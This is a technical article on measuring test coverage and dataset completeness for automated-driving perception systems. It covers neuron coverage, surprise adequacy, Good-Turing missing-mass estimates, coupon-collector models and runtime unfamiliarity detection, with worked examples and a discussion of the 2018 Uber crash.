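Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the predictions less balanced. In one trial with 30 images of each handwritten digit, the researchers raised coverage by about 40%, and 45% of the network's answers became "8". Images of that digit tend to activate more neurons, so turning other digits into eights is an easy way to raise coverage.

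The threshold also had a large effect. The original sets of 100 images activated an average of 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, but only 1.2% at 0.75. The total number of neurons also depends on what is counted as a neuron. For the steering network DAVE-2, Pei and colleagues list 1,560 neurons and Harel-Canada and colleagues list 82,669, probably because the first team counted each image filter once and the second counted it at every position in the image.

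Other work also questioned the value of high coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial images, not from high coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) described an experiment in which researchers retrained models on images generated to raise coverage. Coverage rose, but model quality did not rise accordingly.

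The 2020 experiment is strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about selecting real recordings by coverage. The attack algorithm optimised for two goals at once, so giving more weight to varied activations left less room to optimise for causing errors. Errors caused by slightly altered pixels are also a poor substitute for faults such as missing a pedestrian in low sun. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

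### The case for keeping coverage

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, defend coverage in general but criticise one recent version of it. They argue that coverage and fault finding are different properties. A test set containing only edge cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary situations untested, so it should not necessarily have high coverage.

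They do want a coverage measure to meet some basic conditions. It should never fall when engineers add a test, it should not depend on the order of the tests, and it should have a maximum. Neural Coverage, which other researchers proposed in 2023, meets none of these conditions. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the activations. Two images with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

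The inventors addressed this by ignoring any image that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the images. It is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 images come first and 100 if they come last. On real test sets, shuffling the images changed the result by up to 10.42%.

The defence is reasonable, because a low correlation with fault finding does not by itself make a coverage measure invalid. But developers need a reason to believe that filling a coverage gap makes an undiscovered failure less likely. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend testing measures on a variety of faults, including deliberately planted ones. *M³-Test* likewise evaluates its test sets by the failures they expose as well as by input coverage.

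### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how much the network's response to a new image differs from its responses to the training data. They call the list of activations for an image its activation trace. For a classifier, they calculate

surprise = a / b

where a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class.

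Suppose a network has two neurons, and a training image of a pedestrian has the trace (11, 2) while one of a lamp post has the trace (1, 2). The distance b between these traces is 10. A new image with the trace (8, 6), which the network classifies as a pedestrian, lies 5 from the training pedestrian, so its surprise is 0.5. Another image classified as a pedestrian, with the trace (11, 3), lies 1 from the training pedestrian, so its surprise is 0.1.

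A second version also works for outputs without classes, such as steering angles. It estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new trace and takes the negative natural logarithm of that density. A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2.

To calculate surprise coverage, engineers must choose an upper limit by hand, divide the range below it into equal intervals and find the percentage of intervals that contain at least one test image. With a limit of 2 and four intervals, images with surprises of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 fill two intervals, for a coverage of 50%. The limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used limits between 5 and 2,000 for the density version, depending on the network.

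The networks made more errors on images with higher surprise scores, which supports using the score to find difficult cases. In a retraining experiment with altered images, the largest reported improvement in accuracy was 77.5% in relative terms, but the better network still classified less than 29% of the altered images correctly.

A single number per image is also a crude description. A child behind a van and a wheelchair user in heavy rain may both have a surprise of 1.2, so a dataset with only one of them would still cover that interval. Surprise adequacy can also be too slow to calculate. According to *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a team at the camera maker Axis Communications tried it but chose another measure, partly because the calculation did not scale to its dataset.

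### Coverage in a generative model's latent space

Engineers can measure coverage with a second network, a variational autoencoder, instead of the network under test. One half compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the other half reconstructs the image from them. For handwritten digits, one variable might correspond to stroke thickness.

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides each latent variable into k sections that are equally likely in the model. With κ variables, there are k^κ combinations of sections, and full coverage requires at least one image in each. Two variables with three sections each give nine combinations, so four images in different combinations cover 44%. Ten such variables give 59,049 combinations. Requiring only every pair of sections from different variables, as in a condition table, reduces this to 405, because there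 are 45 pairs of variables with nine combinations each. *TEASMA* (2023) describes a measure of this kind, called Input Distribution Coverage.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl see an advantage in combining measures that depend on the tested network with measures that do not. An independent measure also still applies after developers retrain the perception network, whereas neuron coverage must be recalculated.

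The autoencoder can also generate new test images. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) used a related model to produce thousands of realistic, labelled images that exposed faults in well-trained networks. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) added an autoencoder to DeepXplore, which then stopped generating images that failed the paper's validity check. This partly answers the complaint about unnatural tests.

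However, "valid" here means similar to the autoencoder's training data. If nobody in that data carries a large mirror, the check may reject a real photograph of someone who does. *TEASMA* notes that Input Distribution Coverage measures only inputs that follow the distribution of the autoencoder's training data. Developers also can't control which features the latent variables represent, so the variables may track the colour of the sky but not whether a pedestrian is partly hidden.

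### Embeddings and groups of failures

Large vision models provide richer features than a small autoencoder. They turn each image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and images with similar content usually have similar embeddings. Engineers can calculate the share of fleet recordings that have at least one verification record within a chosen distance. If 9,700 of 10,000 fleet recordings have such a neighbour, coverage is 97%. The result again depends heavily on the chosen distance.

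Full coverage of this kind may require few images. In a small experiment, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compressed the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into a simpler feature space and grouped them into 40 clusters. Just 40 images, one from each cluster, covered all the clusters. Even if those images were a random sample, 40 correct answers would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 7%.

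Embeddings can also help engineers find groups of failures that they hadn't listed. The engineers cluster the test images by their embeddings, calculate the miss rate in each cluster and inspect the worst ones. A vision-language model, which places text and images in the same space, can suggest a description of a cluster, such as "person behind a reflective umbrella". Engineers can then search the archive for more examples.

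Engineers need new recordings to confirm a high-error group found by clustering, because some clusters will have high miss rates by chance. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians everywhere and engineers divide 100,000 images into 1,000 clusters of 100, three or four clusters will still have a miss rate of 5% or more. Clustering also cannot find a group that both the detector and the annotators overlooked.

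None of the experiments above used lidar or fused sensor data. The same calculations work on features from a lidar network or from a layer that merges several sensors, but the results depend on the features' relative scale. In Neural Coverage, which adds up values from all layers, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network tested. Camera features could dominate a fused distance in the same way, so that a recording with an unusual lidar signal but an ordinary image looks familiar. Engineers can reduce this risk by also calculating the distance for each sensor separately.

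### Dividing the whole image space into clusters

Peleska and colleagues go further and try to turn coverage into an error probability for their train obstacle detector. They analyse the trained network mathematically to identify classification clusters and equivalence classes that partition the space of all possible input images. They then use statistical tests based on this partition to estimate the remaining probability of a classification error, with an upper confidence limit. If the estimate is too high, developers can train the network further. The estimate could replace the assumed miss rates in the train's hazard calculation.

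The researchers call this a grey-box method because it uses the network's internal structure. They argue that testers need that structure to show that the tests have covered the network's neurons and the connections between its layers.

A simplified calculation shows how a partition can lead to such a bound. The overall error rate is the sum, over all clusters, of each cluster's share of operation multiplied by the error rate within it. Suppose there are three clusters and the network makes no errors in the tests. For 95% confidence in all three limits together, each limit is about 4.1 divided by the number of tests:

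| Cluster | Share in operation | Tests without an error | Upper limit within the cluster | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30,000 | 0.014% | 0.0123% |
| B | 9.9% | 10,000 | 0.041% | 0.0041% |
| C | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.0004% |

The total is 0.0168%, or about one error in 6,000 images. If engineers had ignored the clusters and tested 41,000 images drawn at random from operation, they could have claimed one error in 13,700 images. The partition provides more information about the rare cluster C, but it does not necessarily reduce the amount of testing needed.

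If the network were either right on every image in a cluster or wrong on every one, a single correct result would show that it is right on the whole cluster, and only untested clusters could contain undetected errors. This assumption needs separate evidence, because two images can activate a network similarly even when only one of them shows an obstacle. The shares in the second column must also be measured in operation, since the network's structure does not show how often fog occurs on a railway line.

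### When an unfamiliar danger looks familiar

All these measures share a weakness. A model that reduces 6.2 million pixel values to a few hundred features must give many different images nearly the same features. Suppose a person carries a large mirror across the road, and the mirror reflects the asphalt. If the features of this image match those of an empty road, the image activates no new neuron, has low surprise, falls into a latent section that is already full, and joins an existing cluster. Coverage can therefore reach 100% without any such image in the dataset.

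The problem is worst when engineers measure coverage with the features of the network under test. If its last layers represent the person with the mirror as empty road, that explains both why the detector misses the person and why the recording resembles ones already in the dataset.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo found a case of this kind when they used surprise to separate manipulated digit images from ordinary ones. They measured the separation with a score on which 50% is no better than guessing. For one type of attack, the density version scored 99.48% on features from the first layer but only 37.96% on those from the last hidden layer, where the manipulated images looked less surprising than ordinary test images. Comparing several layers would have revealed the problem here. Adding an independent model can also help, unless its training data lack the same situations.

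Engineers can test a measure by withholding a known condition from the data used to build the feature space. For example, they can remove all wheelchair users, choose a limit that flags 5% of ordinary frames as unfamiliar, and check how many frames with wheelchair users it flags. If it flags only 10% of them, the measure is hardly useful for finding wheelchair users. A result of 90% would show that the measure works for wheelchair users, but it may not work as well for other missing conditions, such as people carrying mirrors.

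### Choosing which recordings to label

A measure that flags 90% of an unfamiliar group can save a lot of labelling work, even if it also flags about 5% of ordinary frames. Suppose a fleet archive contains a million unlabelled frames, and 100 of them show such a group. The measure would flag about 50,000 ordinary frames and 90 of the 100. Annotators who labelled the same number of frames at random would find about five of the 100. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) cites an industrial case study from 2020 on using surprise adequacy to reduce labelling costs for autonomous driving.

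For this purpose, the measure only has to be better than random selection. It can also help engineers remove near-duplicates or compare a new city's recordings with the existing dataset before they decide where to film.

A claim that the dataset is complete would depend on the other 10 frames, which score as familiar on the measure and remain unlabelled among about 950,000 others. Annotators could estimate how many such frames remain by labelling a random sample of the unflagged frames, but a sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none of the 10.

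## Estimating which kinds of situation are still missing

Searching for unusual frames one by one is slow when only a few remain among a million. Engineers can instead estimate how much is missing by counting the kinds of situation that appear only once in the dataset. If there are many, other kinds have probably been missed by chance. The next recording is less likely to contain something new if even the rarest kind has appeared 50 times.

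### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea into a formula while breaking codes in the Second World War. If a dataset has n cases and n₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / n

The missing mass is the chance that the next drive is of a kind not yet recorded. Suppose a team records 10,000 drives, assigns each to one kind of situation, and finds 40 kinds that occur only once. The missing mass is then about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%.

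The formula works because we can remove any drive from the dataset and treat it as the next one to arrive. It shows a new kind of situation only if that kind occurs in none of the other 9,999 drives, which is true for 40 of the 10,000 drives.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026) prove in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 5/(n − 2), however many kinds exist and however common each one is. They also cite a sharper limit of 1/n by Herbert Robbins. For 10,000 drives, Robbins's limit allows a typical error of one percentage point, which is more than twice the estimate. The paper's other limit, 4N/(n − 2)², is better when the total number of kinds, N, is small. With 200 kinds, it allows a typical error of 0.28 points, but engineers don't know N, because it includes the unseen kinds.

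These limits hold even for the least favourable mix of kinds. A rough standard error, calculated from the counts, is √(n₁ + 2n₂)/n, where n₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If n₂ is 20, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points, and the missing mass is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

The estimate can be zero even when a kind of situation is missing. A kind with a probability of one in 10,000 per drive has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 drives. If it is absent and all the other kinds are common, no kind occurs exactly once, so the formula gives zero.

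The formula also requires independent cases drawn in their natural proportions. Each of the 40 rare situations might fill 100 consecutive frames. If the team counted frames instead of drives, none of them would be counted exactly once, and the estimate would drop from 0.4% to zero.

### Missing mass and the number of missing kinds

The missing mass can be small even when many kinds of situation are missing. *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019), a master's thesis written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, shows this with real driving data. Twenty people drove a fixed 46-kilometre route by day in dry weather. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 cells and defined each class of situation by which cells contained a vehicle. With up to six vehicles, 2,510 classes are possible.

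| Vehicles within 15 metres | Possible classes | Classes seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 79 | 79 |
| 3 | 220 | 215 |
| 4 | 495 | 252 |
| 5 | 792 | 66 |
| 6 | 924 | 4 |

The 23,412 records contained 616 classes, of which 163 occurred once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next record belongs to an unseen class is therefore 0.7%, although three-quarters of all classes were missing. Many of the missing classes are crowded arrangements that may hardly ever occur on that route.

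Celin then treated the total of 2,510 as unknown and estimated it with three formulas that biologists use to count animal species. The results were 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494. If every class were equally common, the total would be about 620, so nearly all of the difference comes from how each formula corrects for unequal frequencies. The lowest result also depends on a cutoff between rare and common classes, which Celin chose to bring it closer to the middle result. Engineers can estimate the chance that the next case is new much more reliably than how many kinds are still missing.

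### The coupon-collector model

Someone who collects football stickers quickly finds the common ones and then buys many packets for the last few. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, applied this "coupon collector's problem" to traffic. They treat each recorded scenario as a random draw from a list of types:

1. They measure how often each known type occurs in the recordings.
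2. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, and scale down the others so that the total remains 100%.
3. A program draws types at random until each has appeared at least once, and repeats this many times.
4. They find the number of draws that is enough in, say, 95% of the runs.

If the team has collected more scenarios than this without meeting a new type, it can stop. The researchers tried the method on four lists. The six-type city list comes from real driving data collected in the US, and the other three are invented.

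| List | Known types | Rarest known type | Scenarios needed if the new type has probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 15 | 2.5% | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, extended | 45 | 0.3% | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City | 6 | 0.19% | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, extended | 30 | 0.01% | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these figures are close to 3/p, where p is the probability of the new type, because the calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound. (By that formula, the last figures for the two motorway lists are about 11% too high.) The extended city list needs far more scenarios in the first column because it contains known types that are rarer than the hypothetical one, and the program doesn't stop until these have appeared too. A team that already has recordings of these known types doesn't need to wait for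 them, and about 3,000 scenarios are enough to rule out one new type with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

A team that wants a dataset to include every kind on a list has to plan for the rarest. If there are k kinds and none has a probability below p, the chance that n independent cases miss at least one is no more than k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ ln(k / 0.05) / p

If there are 100 kinds and the rarest has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 76,000 cases. If all 100 were equally common, 760 would be enough. The number of kinds matters much less than the probability of the rarest one. With 1,000 kinds and the same rarest probability, the requirement rises only to about 99,000 cases.

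Hauer and colleagues assume that the draws are independent and that the recordings cover the whole driving task. They warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. Their model also considers only one undiscovered type at a time. A thousand undiscovered types, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, would together make up 1% of traffic, but a test that only rules out types more common than 1 in 10,000 would not rule out any of them. The Good-Turing estimate gives the combined probability of all undiscovered types.

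### How merging categories hides gaps

Both methods count kinds, so the result depends on what engineers treat as one kind. The 10,000 drives in the first example can produce almost any missing mass:

| How the team groups the drives | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Every drive is its own kind | 10,000 | 100% |
| Original list | 40 | 0.4% |
| The 40 rare kinds merged in pairs | 0 | 0% |
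| All 40 merged into "other" | 0 | 0% |

The last grouping also hides future discoveries, because a person carrying a mirror would simply count as another "other".

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort scenarios from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, into a chosen number of categories. They then used the coupon-collector model to calculate, with 95% confidence, how many scenarios a complete dataset would need.

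| Categories | New category at 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

By the first column, their training set of 9,841 scenarios is complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. In a poster on the study, Roßberg and colleagues describe a trade-off between the purity of the categories and completeness. Coarse categories need less data but may combine scenarios that differ in ways that matter. The researchers had no reliable measure for choosing the best number of categories.

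The figures are not estimates for real roads, because the team had selected roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and drives without a lane change. The jump from 3,853 to 29,986 is also weak evidence about undiscovered categories. A category containing only one of the 9,841 scenarios would take about 29,500 draws to reappear with 95% confidence, so the finer division probably created at least one such category. By the Good-Turing formula, one such category implies a missing mass of only 0.01%.

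Neither figure would reveal a new kind of scenario, because the network assigns every scenario to the most similar existing category. It would assign a car driving the wrong way to one of the 64, and the number of new categories would remain zero. To count that scenario as new, engineers would need to limit how much a scenario can differ from the others in its category.

Learned categories can also be unstable. Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering*, added a distant car that had no influence on the driver to 50 lane-change scenarios. Only 6.8% of the altered scenarios stayed in their original category. After the researchers trained the network to recognise the manoeuvre and the influence of each neighbouring vehicle, 56.8% stayed. Both percentages fit a total of 44 scenarios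 better than 50. If an irrelevant car can move a scenario to another category, some of the kinds that appear only once will be artefacts of the clustering.

Written rules avoid this instability. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, for example, assigns classes by explicit logic, so an extra car changes the class only if a rule refers to it. However, the rules may not cover something that the recordings contain. Glasmacher and colleagues address this problem in a 2024 paper on how to argue that a scenario concept, meaning the whole scheme of categories and descriptions, is complete. De Gelder and colleagues link this kind of argument to whether the collected scenarios describe all relevant details in the driving data.

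At the crossing, the scheme might record everyone's position and speed but not how much of a pedestrian a parked van hides. More driving would not fill that gap. Engineers have to go through the details that could affect detection and show where the scheme records each one or why they can leave it out. They should do this before counting kinds of situation, so that they can't choose a grouping because it gives a favourable result.

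### Saturation curves

Engineers can also plot the number of different kinds against the number of recorded cases. The curve rises steeply at first and flattens as new kinds become rarer. To remove the effect of the order in which cases arrived, they can average over random subsets of each size, which ecologists call rarefaction. From n − 1 cases to n, the averaged curve rises by exactly n₁/n, the Good-Turing estimate.

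Celin's curve is nearly flat for scenes with up to three vehicles. He had found 294 of 299 classes, only five of the 294 had appeared just once, and the three formulas gave totals between 295 and 307. For scenes with up to six vehicles, the curve is still rising. The numbers of classes seen once, twice and three times were all increasing, and the formulas' estimates differed widely.

Extending a curve beyond the data is risky. A classical formula by Good and Toulmin predicts the number of new kinds in a further t × n cases as

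t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

Celin found 163 classes once, 77 twice and 43 three times. For 10% more data (t = 0.1), the formula predicts about 16 new classes. For new data three times the size of the original dataset (t = 3), the first three terms are 489, −693 and 1,161, so the sum swings widely as terms are added, and small changes in the counts can shift it a lot. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that extrapolating this far requires extra assumptions.

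A flat curve can also be misleading. A team that drives one route all summer will stop finding new kinds of situation, but its curve will rise again at the first snowfall. Averaging over random subsets hides this jump, so engineers should also plot the cases in the order they recorded them.

### Frequency and harm

The missing mass measures how often new kinds will appear, not how dangerous they are. A bus with a new paint scheme may appear in one approach out of 500 and a person lying in the road in one out of 500,000, so the bus adds 1,000 times as much to the missing mass.

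*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes a measure that can take harm into account. The measure is the total probability of all states that have fewer than τ records. With τ = 1 this is the missing mass, and with τ = 5 it also includes states with one to four records. The risk-weighted version multiplies each probability by a weight for the consequences of an error.

They tested the measure on wrist-sensor recordings of human activities and on 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. For τ = 5, it was 94.9% on both datasets. They conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning systems.

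The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the result depends on how finely the researchers divided the data. The sensor dataset had 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities. If each activity were one state, at most 11 could have exactly four recordings, and the measure could not exceed 2.6%. To reach 94.9%, they must have split the activities by orientation and intensity into at least 397 states.

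The published percentages also leave out unseen states. Pal and colleagues present the Good-Turing formula, but for these results they used each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen states a probability of zero. The 94.9% for the hospital data means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis with fewer than five cases. This percentage helps identify diagnoses with few cases, but it does not estimate how many future patients will have a diagnosis that is missing from the data.

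Their example of risk weighting requires 150 recordings per activity. Walking has 307, so it adds nothing. Going downstairs makes up 8.6% of the data and has a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.052. Falling backwards makes up 7.3% but has a weight of 1, so it adds more, 0.073. Engineers could use such weights to decide what to record next at the crossing, but they can't assign a weight to a situation nobody has thought of.

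### Deciding when to stop

Hauer and colleagues leave open which probability of an undiscovered type is acceptable. For the crossing, engineers can derive a limit from the permitted miss rate of one in 10,000. The overall rate has two parts:

overall miss rate = (1 − m) × miss rate in known kinds + m × miss rate in new kinds

where m is the missing mass. Suppose the engineers reserve half of the permitted rate, one in 20,000, for new kinds. If the function misses one pedestrian in ten when a situation is new, m may be at most one in 2,000, or 0.05%. The 0.4% in the first example is eight times too high. If they make no assumption about the miss rate in new kinds, m may be at most one in 20,000.

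To check the limit, they can fix the list of kinds and then record new approaches in their natural proportions. If 6,000 approaches include no kind outside the list, the zero-failure bound supports a missing mass below one in 2,000. With 60,000 such approaches, it supports one below one in 20,000. Unlike the coupon-collector calculation, this test covers all undiscovered kinds together.

The assumed miss rate of one in ten also needs evidence. Engineers can check how the function performed the first time each rare kind of situation appeared, before anyone used those recordings to improve it. If the function detected the pedestrian in 97 of 100 first encounters, one in ten is a reasonable upper limit. This holds only for situations similar to those already found, and only if the labels include the pedestrians that the function missed.

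If too much is missing, the team can deliberately collect more examples of the kinds of situation with little coverage. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a driving challenge, divides driving clips into 240 cells according to speed changes, steering and surrounding traffic. It identifies the cells with few clips in one dataset and fills them with clips from another. However, *Towards Safer Cities* notes that temporary changes to the road and interactions between road users are difficult to plan, so teams have to capture them when they occur.

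Collecting situations deliberately improves the dataset but invalidates the Good-Turing estimate. If the team records every rare kind a second time, no kind occurs only once and the estimate falls to zero, although the chance of meeting a new kind has hardly changed. The team therefore needs a separate random sample for the estimate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in operation

Some new kinds of situation will appear only after the cars are in service. A runtime detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks, and the car can slow down or save the recording if the score is too high. Pal and colleagues list common ways to calculate the score, such as using the network's confidence in its answer or the distance between the input's features and those of the training data.

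Suppose that 0.4% of approaches are of a new kind, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 1% of ordinary approaches. Among 10,000 approaches, it correctly flags 36, misses four and raises about 100 false alarms. If the car slows down at every alarm, it slows down about once every 74 approaches. The share of approaches that are new and unflagged falls from 0.4% to 0.04%.

The four overlooked approaches may be the most dangerous, because a detector that uses the perception network's own features can miss the same things the network misses, as with the person carrying a mirror. In the 2018 study of surprise adequacy, one score based on such features was worse than chance at distinguishing manipulated images from ordinary ones.

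Conformal prediction and shift detection can also leave gaps in rare situations unnoticed. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability is an average over all inputs, and the guarantee requires representative calibration data. If a kind of situation makes up 0.4% of approaches and the set never contains the right answer there, the average falls by at most 0.4 percentage points. Shift detection compares recent inputs with the training data, but Pal and colleagues point out that it can correctly report no change while rare situations remain poorly covered.

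### Reports from the field

A fleet encounters rare situations much sooner than a test team does. If 1,000 cars each make 100 approaches a day, a situation with a probability of one in 10 million per approach occurs about every 100 days. A single test car would need 274 years on average. Crashes, hard braking, complaints and alarms from the runtime detector can help engineers identify these situations. Once engineers understand the cause, the situation becomes a known scenario in the sense of ISO 21448, and they can search the archive for similar recordings and collect more.

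In 2018, a developer discovered a missing condition only after a fatal crash. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. The board also blamed the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and the company's inadequate safety procedures.

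No number of recordings at marked crossings would have revealed this gap. The Good-Turing estimate applies only to the kind of driving that was sampled, and a sample of approaches to marked crossings contains nobody who crosses elsewhere.

Field reports also cover only the situations that a person or a system noticed. To estimate what the reports miss, the fleet should save a small random sample of approaches as well, and people should label them without seeing the function's output.

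### A new model, sensor or region

Retraining a network can change which differences between situations matter, even though the situations occur in traffic as often as before. For example, the new network may have trouble with reflective coats, while the old one treated all coats alike. If engineers then split "coat" into two kinds, some combinations that were common become rare, and the estimated missing mass rises. Engineers also need to estimate the miss rate afresh in the new kinds. Hauer and colleagues give a similar example from planning. A recorded gap in traffic may reveal a fault in a planner that changes lane too closely, but a more cautious version won't change lane there, so the recording no longer tests the manoeuvre.

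A new sensor has its own disturbances. If the manufacturer adds a lidar, the list needs new kinds of situation for spray and dirty covers. Their counts start at zero, however many camera images the team has, because the existing recordings contain no examples of them.

In a new region, both the list and the frequencies can be wrong. Hauer and colleagues mention that drivers on German motorways must keep to the right when possible, and that bicycles share the road with cars in India but often have their own lanes in European cities. A short local trial can show how much has changed. If 30 of the first 1,000 approaches in a new city are of kinds that are not on the list, the missing mass is about 3%, and the 0.4% from the old city no longer applies. The engineers have to add the new kinds to the list and restart the count, continuing until 6,000 fresh local approaches contain nothing new.
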